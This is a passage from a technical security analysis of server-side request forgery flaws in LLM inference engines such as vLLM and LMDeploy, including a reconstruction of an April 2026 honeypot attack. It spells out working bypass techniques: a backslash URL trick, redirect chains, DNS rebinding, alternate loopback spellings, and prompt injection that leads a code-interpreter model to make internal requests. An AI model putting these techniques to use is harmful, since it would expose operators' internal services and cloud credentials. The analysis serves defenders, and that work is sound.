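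| Flaw | Score | Login needed | Secrets exposed | Data altered | Service disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-25960 | 5.4 | Yes | Low | None | Low |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-25960 | 7.1 | Yes | High | None | Low |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-25960 | 9.8 | No | High | High | High |
| LMDeploy, redirect flaw | 7.7 | No | High, on other systems only | None | None |
| LMDeploy, redirect flaw | 9.2 | No | None | High | Low |

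OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) scores the flaw 5.4, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) scores it 7.1. The only difference is whether the attacker learns a little or a lot, which again depends on the decoder. If the attacker can map the network but can't read text, 5.4 is the better score, and vLLM's code supports that score. A scorer who expects attackers to read credentials or see internal images will choose 7.1.

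NVD raised its score from 7.1 to 9.8 on June 30, 2026, according to vuln.today. Part of the increase is reasonable, because many operators run vLLM without an API key, and removing the login requirement would by itself raise the score to 8.2. The rest comes from rating the damage to data and availability as high, which gives the flaw the same score as one that lets a stranger run any program on the server. A media loader that can only send GET requests gives an attacker far less control than that. vuln.today's own automated assessment is 8.2, with limited damage to data and the comment that "availability impact is not demonstrated".

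Both LMDeploy scores come from VulnCheck. OSV ties the 7.7 to CVE-2026-63764. The 9.2 appears in VulnCheck's *lmdeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass of Private-IP Guard*. This is probably the same flaw, since the advisory describes the same bypass and credits the same researcher, George Chen, although it points to a different code change as the fix. The 7.7 is based on an attacker who can only read secrets on other systems, while the 9.2 is based on one who learns nothing but can seriously alter data, both in LMDeploy and beyond it. The 9.2 may be a mistake, because it fits poorly with the advisory's text, which is about access to internal services and the metadata service.

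LMDeploy's original flaw has a severity score of 7.5, which would fall to 5.3 if the exposure of secrets were rated low instead of high. OSV gives the same 5.3 for leaking a file path and a username.

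## Why inference servers are exposed

An inference server can be exposed because outsiders can easily reach it or because it can reach many other systems. An SSRF attack requires some of both, since the attacker must get a prompt to the server and there must be a nearby system worth contacting.

### How many servers strangers can reach

In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) counted public servers using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They looked for 15 programs for running language models or building on them, and identified each by features such as its default port or web page title. Manual checks of samples found an average false-positive rate of 2.8%. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 services. Nearly half, 155,423, were copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, and 6,077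 were vLLM. LMDeploy and SGLang were not among the 15. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, so it isn't a count of inference engines.

A server listed in a search engine may still reject requests without credentials. To test this, the researchers sent such requests to paths in each program's documentation. They got responses from 14.69% of the Ollama servers but only 19 of the 6,077 vLLM servers (about 0.3%). *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, their 2025 preprint, reported much higher rates of 80% for Ollama and 2.76% for vLLM. Both versions report 309 responses from a sample of Ollama servers, but the preprint gives the sample size as 384 and the later version as 877. The later version also excludes generic replies with no real content, which leaves 134 responses (15.28%). That is close to the 14.69% found across all the Ollama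 servers, so the lower figures are better supported.

The low rate for vLLM offers limited reassurance. Of the 6,077 servers, 5,775 were on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and only 189 were on port 8000, vLLM's default. Most of them probably stood behind a proxy or other front end. The search also matched "vLLM" in page titles, so it may have missed plain API servers, which have little reason to show a web page.

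The risk of SSRF depends mainly on whether a stranger can send a prompt. Only 300 of the Ollama servers responded to a chat request, while 22,503 gave their version number. But a chat request has to name a model installed on the server, so a standard test can fail even on a server that accepts prompts from anyone. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Benjamin Marr ran a more realistic test for the security company Intruder. He used public logs of website certificates to find hosts with names like "ai" or "llm", selected Ollama servers that listed a model, and sent them the word "Hello". Of more than 5,000 servers, 31% answered. Because he selected hosts by name, that rate may not hold for Ollama servers in general.

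Ollama's installer leaves the server closed to the internet. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), people change one setting to use the model from another computer, and the program then listens on every network interface without requiring a password. Other researchers' counts of exposed servers differ by a factor of more than 20. The largest count is in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, from a joint project with the scanning company Censys. The smallest comes from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, described in Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Censys' *Ollama Drama* helps explain the difference.

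| Source | What the researchers counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search engine | 155,423 |
| Hou and colleagues | Entries that responded without credentials | 22,831 |
| LeakIX | Servers with no login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Censys | Servers identified with high confidence | About 10,600 |
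| Cornelißen | Open servers in Rapid7's scan | 7,675 |

More than half of the open hosts that Censys first found were in one Amazon network, and many looked like honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks. The SentinelLABS total includes many machines that were online only briefly, since 36% of the hosts appeared in only one observation. The lower counts suggest around ten thousand genuine Ollama servers are open at any one time.

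Censys (2026), which counted AI software more broadly, found at least one of 43 AI tools on more than 294,000 public IP addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% required HTTP authentication. Some of the other 98% may still restrict access, because a program can check users on its own login page.

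Attackers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral put online in late October 2026 to imitate misconfigured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Most callers only gathered information about the servers. About three-quarters of the requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

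Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers it studied, or 54.8%. On 1,817 servers, the installed models included one downloaded from a bare IP address. If outsiders started those downloads, they were already using an ordinary Ollama feature to choose where someone else's server sends its requests.

These numbers don't measure how many servers are vulnerable to SSRF. SentinelLABS found vision capabilities on 22% of its hosts, but an attack through the image_url field also requires an engine that downloads images, which can't be determined from a list of models. The server's location also matters, because a computer in someone's home has no cloud role to steal. By SentinelLABS's grouping, the largest cloud providers had 32% of the hosts, and home and telecom networks had another 32%.

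Scans also miss engines that have no public port but serve a public chatbot. If the chatbot passes users' image URLs to the engine, an attacker can exploit the flaw without knowing the engine's address.

### What vLLM's API key leaves open

A default vLLM server doesn't require a login, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). An operator can set a key with the option `--api-key`, but the key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, such as the chat path `/v1/chat/completions`. vLLM's *Security*, a page of the project's documentation, lists the paths on the same server that stay open in version 0.19.0 even with a key. These are the main ones:

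| Path | What a caller without the key can do |
|---|---|
| `/invocations` | Run the same inference functions as the `/v1` paths |
| `/inference/v1/generate` | Generate text |
| `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank` | Use the model for other tasks |
| `/pause`, `/resume` | Stop and restart generation for everyone |
| `/scale_elastic_ep` | Trigger a scaling operation |
| `/version`, `/load` | Read the version number and how busy the server is |
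| `/collective_rpc`, in development mode only | Run arbitrary internal methods of the engine |

The `/invocations` path matters most for SSRF. vLLM includes it to run on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and it can take the same media addresses as the chat path because it leads to the same functions. GitLab's page confirms this for a different flaw, the memory bug that let attackers run code through a corrupt file. An attacker could send the address of a malicious video to `/invocations`, and vLLM would process the video without requiring the key. Anyone who can reach the port should therefore be able to use the media loader, even when the operator believes the server requires a login. This supports scoring vLLM's SSRF flaws as attacks that need no login.

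Until version 0.22.0, callers could also get past the key on the `/v1` paths themselves. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* lists every earlier version from 0.3.0 onwards as affected. vLLM decided whether a request needed the key by checking if its path began with `/v1`, but it took that path from an address it had rebuilt using the Host header, which the caller writes. Neither the web server underneath vLLM nor the library that rebuilt the address rejected characters such as "/" and "?" in that header, so a caller could use one to change where the path appeared to begin. The rebuilt path then no longer began with `/v1`, so vLLM didn't require the key, but it still used the original path to choose which function to run and started the chat function.

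The security company X41 found this bypass while auditing the source code, according to Corgea's copy of the advisory. It didn't affect servers behind a standards-conforming proxy such as nginx. vLLM's developers recommend using a proxy and not relying on the key alone.

### What the server can reach

An inference server usually has to load a very large model. Many companies keep these models in cloud storage, so the machine needs a role that can read the files. Sysdig writes that GPU machines running vision-language models typically have broad roles that cover both model files and training data, and that often let the machine take on roles in other cloud accounts. The engine doesn't need the training data. Sysdig gives no figures for how common broad roles are, but companies probably use them because one broad role is less work than a separate role for every model. Even if an image request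 can't return the credentials to an attacker, a broad role greatly increases the damage an attacker could do through a more serious flaw on the same machine.

Inference servers also tend to have data stores and internal web services nearby. According to Sysdig, operators typically use Redis to cache prompts, MySQL or Postgres to record usage, and internal web services to control the system. Attackers know this layout, and the one who attacked Sysdig's decoy in April 2026 tried several of these services. The web services are the easiest to abuse through a media loader because they accept its GET requests.

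LMDeploy has its own control endpoints. A large installation can use one engine to process the prompt and another to generate the answer, and an endpoint under `/distserve` closes the connection between them. In the versions affected by the SSRF flaw, this endpoint required no login by default, so anyone who could reach the server and knew or guessed an engine's identifier could interrupt that engine's work. The attacker has to reach the endpoint directly because it takes a POST request, which the media loader can't send.

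Traffic between machines is even less protected. When a model is too large for one machine, several machines each run part of it and constantly exchange intermediate results. vLLM's documentation describes all of this communication as insecure by default, including KV cache transfers between engines. Much of it goes through `torch.distributed`, a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for performance reasons. The component also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere.

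vLLM uses `torch.distributed` even on a single machine, where it can open a port that listens on every network interface by default. An operator who thinks of vLLM as a program with one port may therefore have another one open. The default addresses for KV-cache transfer and for coordinating parallel copies of a model are safer, because they are on loopback, but an operator who spreads the work over several machines has to change them.

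A scheduler in SGLang's software for generating images and other media listened on all network interfaces by default and passed incoming messages to pickle, a Python data format that can run code when loaded. Anyone who could connect to this internal port could run programs on the server. Shodan's *CVE-2026-7301* lists version 0.5.10 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

A media loader is poorly suited to attacking these internal ports because they aren't designed to handle web requests. vLLM's code interpreter, which is off unless an operator enables it, is more useful to an attacker. It lets a model write Python and run it in a container, a partly isolated environment on the same machine. The container has network access by default, so the code may be able to reach the metadata service or a `torch.distributed` port, and it can send any kind of message, not just a GET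 request. An attacker would have to persuade the model to write that code, using prompt injection to achieve SSRF.

### False reports in llm-d

An attacker can also misuse internal services that only receive information. The OSV entry on vLLM's first SSRF flaw gives an example involving llm-d, in which the attacker reports false KV-cache figures.

If a forged report says the caches are 95% full when they are 30% full, the coordinating software may start more GPU servers, which the company has to pay for. If it says the caches on busy servers are nearly empty, the software may shut some of those servers down while people are using them. The forged request comes from a real vLLM container inside the cluster, so a service that accepts reports from any machine in the cluster would accept it.

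An attacker still has to find a service that accepts such a figure in a GET request. The entry's severity score of 7.1 reflects an attack that is complex but could cause major disruption.

### Who should filter the requests

Many developers of inference software expect operators to provide a safe network. vLLM's developers advise operators in the documentation to put their machines on an isolated network and block every incoming connection except those to the API port. PyTorch's developers consider the open port in `torch.distributed` intentional because they built the component for internal use. Ollama's maintainers likewise leave authentication to operators. Users have asked for built-in authentication since October 2023, but in September 2024 the maintainers turned down working code for it and recommended a proxy. They reasoned that companies use many different login systems, which proxies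 already support.

LeakIX calls this negligence, arguing that developers have to ship safe defaults because most people who run Ollama aren't system administrators. Redis and MongoDB also began with open defaults, and their developers changed them after attackers had broken into thousands of servers. In January 2017 alone, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The thousands of open servers show that the advice to use a proxy doesn't reach everyone, but they don't support LeakIX's claim that "nobody does it", because a count of servers without a login can't show how many operators added a proxy.

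Requiring a login would not be enough to prevent SSRF, though. A company that runs a public chatbot and accepts pictures from anyone can follow vLLM's advice exactly, with a firewall that blocks every port but one and a proxy that passes on only chat requests. This stops outsiders from calling `/pause` or connecting to `torch.distributed`. But an attacker can still send a prompt through the open port, as any user is allowed to, and the server then makes the harmful request from inside the network. Isolation helps against SSRF only if it also limits the server's outgoing connections, and a server that downloads pictures from the public web can't be completely cut off from it.

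OSV's entry calls it "problematic" to leave the filtering to an orchestrator, the software that manages a group of servers, because the orchestrator can't easily tell requests that vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a user has caused. This argument is strong when both kinds of request go to the same address. For example, an engine may need the metadata service to get credentials for reading model files, and an attacker wants to reach the same service. A network rule based on addresses and ports has to allow both requests or block both.

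The argument is much weaker for places the engine never needs to contact. The chatbot's engine has no reason to connect to the payroll database, and the operator can block that connection without knowing the prompt. Sysdig's broader rule, that an inference process should make no connections to loopback, private or link-local addresses in normal operation, can't be right for every installation. When vLLM runs across several machines, they exchange results over private addresses, and Sysdig itself describes prompt caches on the same machine as the engine. An operator who followed the rule literally could break a working system or get constant false alarms.

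The media loader should check user-supplied addresses, because only the engine can distinguish them from other addresses. The operator still has to limit what the machine can reach, in case the check fails. vLLM's allowlist puts the check in the media loader but leaves the operator to choose which hosts to allow. This suits a company whose pictures all come from a few known hosts. A public chatbot's users may send pictures from any website, so its operator can't write such a list without turning most users away. That operator needs an engine that accepts public addresses and blocks internal ones by default, which vLLM's first fix did not provide.

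## Why checks on the address fail

A check on a picture's address is safe only if the server contacts only hosts that the check approved. This is hard to guarantee because an engine checks the address with one piece of code and downloads the picture with another, often written by different people. An attacker has to find only one case in which the server contacts a different host from the one that was checked.

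vLLM and LMDeploy check different things. vLLM compares the host's name with the operator's allowlist and never looks up the IP address behind the name. LMDeploy looks up the IP address and refuses it unless it is on the public internet. vLLM's list keeps attackers from supplying a server of their own, but the engine will follow an approved name wherever it leads. LMDeploy's test suits a chatbot whose users send pictures from any website, but an attacker can then start from a public server they control, which is very useful for redirects and DNS rebinding.

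### Two parsers, two hosts

A web address can contain a username before the host, followed by an @ sign. In `https://anna@example.com/`, the username is "anna" and the host is example.com. A backslash makes such an address ambiguous because it isn't valid there and programs handle it differently. Web browsers treat it as a slash, which ends the host, while other software treats it as an ordinary character and continues to the next real slash.

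The advisory for CVE-2026-25960, reproduced by OSV, uses the address `https://httpbin.org\@evil.com/`. Here httpbin.org stands for a host on the operator's allowlist, and evil.com for the place the attacker wants the server to contact. Three Python parsers matter for vLLM, and they split the address like this:

| Parser | Username | Host | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| urllib3 | None | httpbin.org | `/%5C@evil.com/` |
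| yarl | `httpbin.org\` | evil.com | `/` |
| urllib | `httpbin.org\` | evil.com | `/` |

urllib3 ends the host at the backslash and moves everything after it into the path, where %5C is the code for a backslash. yarl takes everything before the @ sign as a username. urllib, which comes with Python, gives the same host as yarl. That is no coincidence, since yarl's developers adapted their splitting function from urllib's, according to a comment in the copy of the source code hosted by GeneNetwork, a genetics project.

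CVE-2026-24779 arose because urllib and urllib3 can find different hosts in the same URL. In the code printed in Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector*, `load_from_url` used urllib to find the host and checked it against the allowlist. It then passed the original string to `requests`, which found the host again with urllib3. In the example, urllib would return evil.com and vLLM would refuse the download. To pass the check, the attacker had to swap the names, putting the forbidden host before the backslash and the approved one after the @ sign. urllib then returned the approved host, and `requests` contacted the forbidden one.

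urllib doesn't fully comply with either RFC 3986 or the WHATWG rules that browsers follow, according to its developers' source notes, which Debian's *parse.py* reproduces. It keeps some quirks of older standards so that existing programs still work. The advisory therefore oversimplifies when it attributes the mismatch to two competing standards, with one parser built to each. A developer who wants to know which host a library will contact can't work it out from the standards and has to test the library.

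vLLM's developers repaired the flaw by using urllib3 in the check as well. `load_from_url` then had the same parser on both sides. But its asynchronous twin, `load_from_url_async`, doesn't download with `requests`. It uses a library called aiohttp, which relies on yarl. The table follows the advisory's example address through the versions that have an allowlist:

| vLLM version | Function | Host checked | Host contacted if the check passes |
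|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11.0 to 0.14.0 | `load_from_url` | evil.com (urllib) | httpbin.org (urllib3) |
| 0.11.0 to 0.14.0 | `load_from_url_async` | evil.com (urllib) | evil.com (yarl) |
| 0.14.1 to 0.16.0 | `load_from_url` | httpbin.org (urllib3) | httpbin.org (urllib3) |
| 0.14.1 to 0.16.0 | `load_from_url_async` | httpbin.org (urllib3) | evil.com (yarl) |
| 0.17.0 onwards | Both | httpbin.org (urllib3) | httpbin.org |

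The entry for `load_from_url_async` before 0.14.1 is an inference from yarl's origin in urllib, and it conflicts with the advisory for CVE-2026-24779, which lists both functions as vulnerable. If the inference is right, the fix made the asynchronous function vulnerable to the backslash trick. vLLM's chat server uses that function so that it can handle other requests while an image downloads. Installing the fix may therefore have made servers with an allowlist easier to attack.

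The fix in 0.17.0 is very small. In vLLM's published source code for 0.16.0, both functions pass `url`, the caller's original string, to the downloader. In the 0.17.0 code, they pass `url_spec.url`, the address as urllib3 rebuilt it after splitting it. The example address becomes `https://httpbin.org/%5C@evil.com/`. The slash now comes before the @ sign, so yarl also parses the host as httpbin.org.

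Giving the downloader the rebuilt address is a sturdier repair than matching the parsers, which works only until somebody changes the download library. The parsers can still follow different rules, but the rebuilt address no longer contains the ambiguous characters that they would read differently. The developers reused this method when they repaired the batch runner in March 2026. *(security) Fix SSRF in batch runner download_bytes_from_url* (jperezdealgaba, 2026) includes a test for the backslash trick, so a later change that made the trick work there again should fail before release.

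### Which version had the first parser repair?

Official records differ on which version introduced the fix for CVE-2026-24779. NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail* and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) give 0.14.1, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* gives 0.15.1.

vLLM 0.14.1 almost certainly fixed CVE-2026-24779. NVD's record lists 0.14.1 as the repaired version and was last changed on January 30, 2026, while 0.15.1 came out in early February, according to NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.15.1*. NVD is unlikely to have listed 0.14.1 if the fix was still unreleased. The notes for 0.15.1 announce security fixes, but FList's copy lists only two, updates to aiohttp and Protobuf. The aiohttp update may have caused the confusion, since CVE-2026-25960 also involves aiohttp.

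OSV lists only 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected by CVE-2026-25960. But if the fix that introduced the mismatch arrived in 0.14.1, then 0.14.1 has the flaw too, and so presumably does 0.15.0, which NewReleases shows as the next release. A scanner that uses OSV's range would report both as safe. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by running 0.17.0 or later.

### Redirects

An attacker can also use an unambiguous address that redirects to another one. When a page has moved, its server can answer with a status code such as 302 and a new address. Download libraries usually request the new address automatically, without returning to the code that called them, so the new address goes unchecked if that code checked only the original.

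vLLM's developers knew about this before they released the allowlist. In September 2025, an automated reviewer of the proposed change warned that the check ignored redirects. The developers merged the change with a follow-up planned. By the time of CVE-2026-24779, the code had a setting, `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS`, that an operator could use to turn redirects off. It leaves them on by default. vLLM's source code from June 2026 still has no check on the address a redirect leads to, so an operator has to choose between following every redirect and following none. Turning them off will break some legitimate pictures, because many sites redirect visitors from an old address to a new one or from "http" to "https".

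The allowlist makes a redirect attack harder because the first address has to be on an approved host. The attacker therefore needs a page on that host that forwards visitors to any address given in the link, known as an open redirect. Login pages and click counters are common places to find one. Allowing a large public website carries more risk of this than allowing only the company's own picture server, which carries little. GitLab's advisory for vLLM's original SSRF flaw classifies it as both SSRF and an open-redirect weakness.

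LMDeploy's check offered no such obstacle. Its function `_is_safe_url()` looked up the host and blocked any IP address that wasn't globally routable, which covers loopback, private and link-local addresses. An attacker could bypass it in version 0.14.0, the newest release when OX Security tested it, as follows:

1. The attacker puts the address of their own public server in the image_url field.
2. `_is_safe_url()` looks up the host, finds a public IP address and approves it.
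3. The media loader asks `requests` to download the picture, with automatic redirects turned on.
4. The attacker's server answers with status 302 and an internal address, such as one on loopback or the metadata service.
5. `requests` contacts the internal address without calling `_is_safe_url()` again.

VulnCheck traces CVE-2026-63764 to a function named `_load_http_url`. The address check was sound and would have refused an internal address that the attacker sent directly, but the loader ran it only once for a download that could involve several hosts.

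LMDeploy's developers fixed the loader by turning off automatic redirects. When the loader receives a redirect, it now runs the safety check on the new address and sends another request only if the address passes. OX Security repeated the attack against the fixed code, which rejected the redirect with the message "Blocked non-global IP detected: 127.0.0.1". Legitimate redirects should still work, which makes this a better solution than vLLM's all-or-nothing setting.

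The `requests` library stops after 30 redirects by default, but code that follows redirects itself needs its own limit, or a hostile server can keep it going indefinitely. When a redirect gives only a path, such as "/new/cat.jpg", the code must also combine the path with the current host before checking the result. If the check and the next request combine them differently, the engine has a parser disagreement again.

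### DNS rebinding

Even an engine that checks every redirect can approve one machine and contact another. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a host's name into an IP address, and whoever controls a domain can change the addresses for its names at any time. In DNS rebinding, the attacker changes the address between the safety check and the download.

Suppose an engine checks the IP address of every host, and an attacker sends it an image URL at `pictures.attacker.example`. The attacker runs the DNS server for that domain.

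| Step | What happens on the inference server | What the attacker's DNS server answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The safety check looks up the name | A public address, valid for 0 seconds |
| 2 | The check finds that the address is public and approves the download | – |
| 3 | The download library looks up the name again | 127.0.0.1 |
| 4 | The library connects to loopback and requests the page | – |

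The URL never changes, there is no redirect, and both DNS lookups return answers that are correct at the time. The check fails because the engine approves a name and then relies on that name still resolving to the same machine.

The "0 seconds" in the first answer tells other computers not to save it. Some networks save answers for a while anyway, so the download may use the public address from the check, and the attack fails. An attacker can try again, and doesn't need to time the change, because the DNS server can pick the public or the loopback address at random for every lookup. An attempt then succeeds if the check gets the public address and the download gets loopback, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. If every lookup gets a fresh answer, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − (¾)¹⁰, or about 94%. Since one prompt can contain several pictures, ten attempts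 may take only one prompt.

The attacker can't reach every internal service this way. The request still carries the attacker's host name in its Host header, so a service that accepts only its own name will reject it. Encrypted connections also fail, because the internal service has no certificate for the attacker's domain and the library closes the connection before requesting the page. But many loopback services use unencrypted HTTP and don't check the Host header, so the attacker can still reach them.

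The remedy is to look up the hostname once, check the resulting IP address, and connect to that exact address. vLLM does something similar for local files. It follows any symbolic links to find a file's real location before comparing the path with the permitted folder. It has no equivalent step for web addresses.

LMDeploy is probably vulnerable to DNS rebinding. According to OX Security, `_is_safe_url()` in version 0.14.0 looked up the host, and the loader then passed the URL to `requests`, which does its own lookup. The redirect fix calls the check more often, but OX Security doesn't describe any change that ties the connection to the approved IP address. If there is none, every redirect gives the attacker another pair of lookups to exploit. OX Security tested only the redirect attack, so the rebinding flaw is inferred from the code's design and not demonstrated.

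vLLM is a different case because it never looks up an IP address as part of its check. An attacker can't change the answer between two lookups when there is only one. If the allowlist is empty, the attacker can send an internal address directly and has no use for rebinding. If the operator has set a list, the attacker needs control over the DNS records of a host on it. That is unlikely for a company's own domain, though it can happen when a domain expires and a stranger registers it, or when a company forgets a name that still points to a cloud service it no longer rents. The attacker could then point the approved name at 127.0.0.1 permanently, and vLLM would connect.

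The published flaws in SGLang and TGI involve no check on the address at all, so an attacker there has no use for rebinding.

The private-address test that vLLM's developers left out of their first fix would also have been open to DNS rebinding, because the sample code, which Miggo reproduces, looks up the host's IP address separately from the download. Registering a domain and running a DNS server is more work for an attacker than typing an address, but not much more.

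### Other ways to write an internal address

Programmers sometimes try to avoid lookups by searching the address for forbidden text such as "localhost" or "127.0.0.1". This fails easily, because an IPv4 address is really a single 32-bit number and old network functions accept it in several notations. These all lead to loopback on a typical Linux machine:

| Spelling | Notation |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.1` | Four decimal numbers |
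| `127.1` | Short form, with the missing parts taken as zero |
| `2130706433` | One decimal number |
| `0x7f000001` | One hexadecimal number |
| `0177.0.0.1` | First part in octal (base 8) |

A search for the text "127.0.0.1" misses other spellings of the same address, such as 2130706433, which is 127 × 256³ + 1. A domain owner can also permanently point an ordinary-looking name to 127.0.0.1, which no search of the URL's text will detect.

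Using a proper address library doesn't necessarily help, because the library and the operating system can also disagree about how to parse an IP address. Current versions of Python's `ipaddress` module accept only the first spelling in the table and raise an error for the others. A programmer may reasonably take the error to mean that the text is a host name and let it through. The operating system then converts the text to 127.0.0.1 when the download starts.

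These spellings should not get past either vLLM's or LMDeploy's check. vLLM requires an exact match with a name on the list, and `2130706433` won't match one. LMDeploy looks up the host before testing it, which turns an unusual spelling into an ordinary address. The same test would be much weaker if it were applied to the caller's text.

A check also has to cover every internal address, and the three ranges in RFC 1918 leave many out. On Linux, a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself even though the address isn't in the loopback range. Another block, from 100.64.0.0 to 100.127.255.255, is meant for use inside internet providers' networks. Python classifies it as neither private nor global, so a check that rejects "private" addresses lets it through, while one that accepts only "global" addresses blocks it. Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is inside that block, at 100.100.100.200.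 LMDeploy's developers chose the safer test, which blocks every address that isn't globally routable.

Checks can also miss IPv6 addresses that lead to internal services. An IPv4 address can be embedded in an IPv6 one, so `::ffff:127.0.0.1` leads to the same loopback service as `127.0.0.1`, but older versions of Python's `ipaddress` module don't classify it as loopback. Amazon's metadata service also has an IPv6 address that customers can turn on, `fd00:ec2::254`, and a rule that blocks only `169.254.169.254` doesn't cover it.

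An attacker can get much of the benefit of rebinding, without the timing, by using a name that has both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address. The attacker gives the name a public IPv4 address and the IPv6 loopback address, `::1`. If the check looks up only IPv4, as Python's older lookup function `gethostbyname` does, it approves the public address. The download library may then connect to loopback over IPv6. A similar attack can work with two IPv4 addresses if the check tests only the first and the library tries the other after a failed connection. The check has to test every address the library might use, or test one and make the library use it.

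A check like LMDeploy's, which blocks all non-global addresses, prevents companies from loading pictures stored on their own internal servers. vLLM's allowlist can approve such a server by name because it ignores IP addresses, but for the same reason it also allows an approved name that resolves to loopback. To work well for companies with and without internal picture servers, an engine would need a list of approved internal hosts and a test that blocks every other internal address.

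### Code paths and ports that the check misses

Even a perfect address check protects only the downloads that pass through it, and vLLM's batch runner downloaded files without using the check. According to jperezdealgaba, the runner also ignored the setting that turns redirects off. An operator who had configured both protections could reasonably have believed they applied to the whole engine.

Instead of sharing MediaConnector's check, the batch runner received its own version, with the same list and the same redirect setting. This closed the hole, but developers now have to keep two checks consistent. If someone later adds a test for internal IP addresses to MediaConnector, the batch runner won't get it automatically.

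Even where the check runs, vLLM compares only the host name and ignores the port. Approving an image server therefore approves every web service on the same machine, including an administration page on another port if the inference server can reach it. An operator can avoid this by keeping images on a host that runs no other services.

### An empty list that permits every host

The commonest failure of vLLM's check is probably that nobody turned it on. The code refuses an address when two conditions hold: the allowlist contains something, and the host isn't on it. In outline:

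```python
if allowed_media_domains and hostname not in allowed_media_domains:
    # refuse the download
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the first condition fails and the engine never compares the host with the list. The developers kept this behaviour when they extended the allowlist to the batch runner. jperezdealgaba describes it as backward compatible, and the change includes tests confirming that the function permits every host when the list is missing or empty.

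The function has no rule against internal addresses, though two other tests in the same set are easy to misread as showing that it does. One confirms that the function blocks the metadata address 169.254.169.254, and the other that it blocks private and loopback addresses. Both pass because the tests set an allowlist that doesn't include those addresses.

The automated reviewer recommended that an empty list should deny every request and that only a missing list should permit them. This would be an improvement for operators who deliberately set an empty list, since they surely mean to allow nothing, but most operators never set the option and would have stayed exposed. The change would also have been awkward in MediaConnector, which replaces a missing list with an empty one as soon as it starts, so the two cases are indistinguishable by the time the check runs.

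The argument for the permissive default is compatibility. If an upgrade blocked all downloads, every application that sends image URLs would stop working until its operator wrote a list of allowed addresses. Compatibility is a much weaker argument against blocking only internal addresses by default, because most applications send public addresses and would be unaffected. Operators of the few that use internal image servers could add those servers to a list of exceptions.

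The default would do less harm if the warnings about it were clearer. For the original flaw, GitLab advises users only to "Upgrade to version 0.11.0 or above" and does not mention setting the list.

NVIDIA's Dynamo, which runs engines such as vLLM across many machines, has the opposite default. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, Dynamo rejects all media requests unless the operator starts it with a particular flag. Someone who runs a text-only model therefore can't expose a media loader by accident. vLLM has a comparable flag, but only for embeddings, which are pictures the caller has already converted into numbers. Dynamo's flag is less help to a company that runs a vision-language model, because the company has to turn media on to use the model and still needs to check where the pictures come from.

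### The same failures outside inference engines

The difficulty also arises outside GPU software and vision-language models. Researchers have reported similar flaws in curl_cffi, a Python library that makes web requests look like a browser's, and in mcp-fetch-server, a tool that downloads web pages for AI assistants. Neither runs a model or decodes images for one. Developers who add a download feature to an AI product can therefore inherit the problem from a library or tool, even if their own engine's media loader is secure.

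## The attack on LMDeploy in April 2026

On April 22, 2026, an attacker used the image_url flaw in LMDeploy against a Sysdig honeypot. Sysdig published an account the same day, listing the target of every request and the times of most. The account is detailed enough to compare with the advisory and LMDeploy's documentation, and some of Sysdig's explanations are better supported than others.

### Ten requests in eight and a half minutes

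Sysdig's decoy was a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy, put online shortly after GitHub published the advisory. Sysdig doesn't describe the decoy's settings, but an ordinary installation would have accepted requests from strangers. According to GCVE's copy of the advisory, LMDeploy listens on every network interface by default and doesn't require an API key.

The first request arrived at 03:35:22 UTC and the last at 03:43:53. All ten requests came from one IP address in Hong Kong, which may have been a proxy, a VPN or a rented cloud machine. Sysdig divides the session into three phases.

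| Phase | Time (UTC) | Request | What it could have told the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:35:22 | Picture from Amazon's metadata service | The name of the machine's role |
| 1 | 03:37:45 | Picture from loopback port 6379 | Whether Redis was running |
| 2 | 03:41:07 | Picture from a callback server | Whether the decoy could download from the internet |
| 2 | By 03:41:58 | The decoy's front page | What software it ran |
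| 2 | By 03:41:58 | `/openapi.json` | Which endpoints it had |
| 2 | By 03:41:58 | Chat request with a different model name and no picture | Whether it accepted that model name |
| 3 | 03:42:35 | Empty command to `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect` | Whether a control endpoint required a login |
| 3 | 03:43:17 | Picture from loopback port 8080 | Whether there was a second web service |
| 3 | 03:43:36 | Picture from loopback port 3306 | Whether MySQL was running |
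| 3 | 03:43:53 | Picture from loopback port 80 | Whether there was an ordinary web server |

Six of the requests used the SSRF flaw. The other four went straight to the decoy, and anyone who could reach its port could have sent them.

### What the attacker could have learned

Sysdig published what the attacker sent but not what the decoy returned, so what the attacker learned is partly guesswork.

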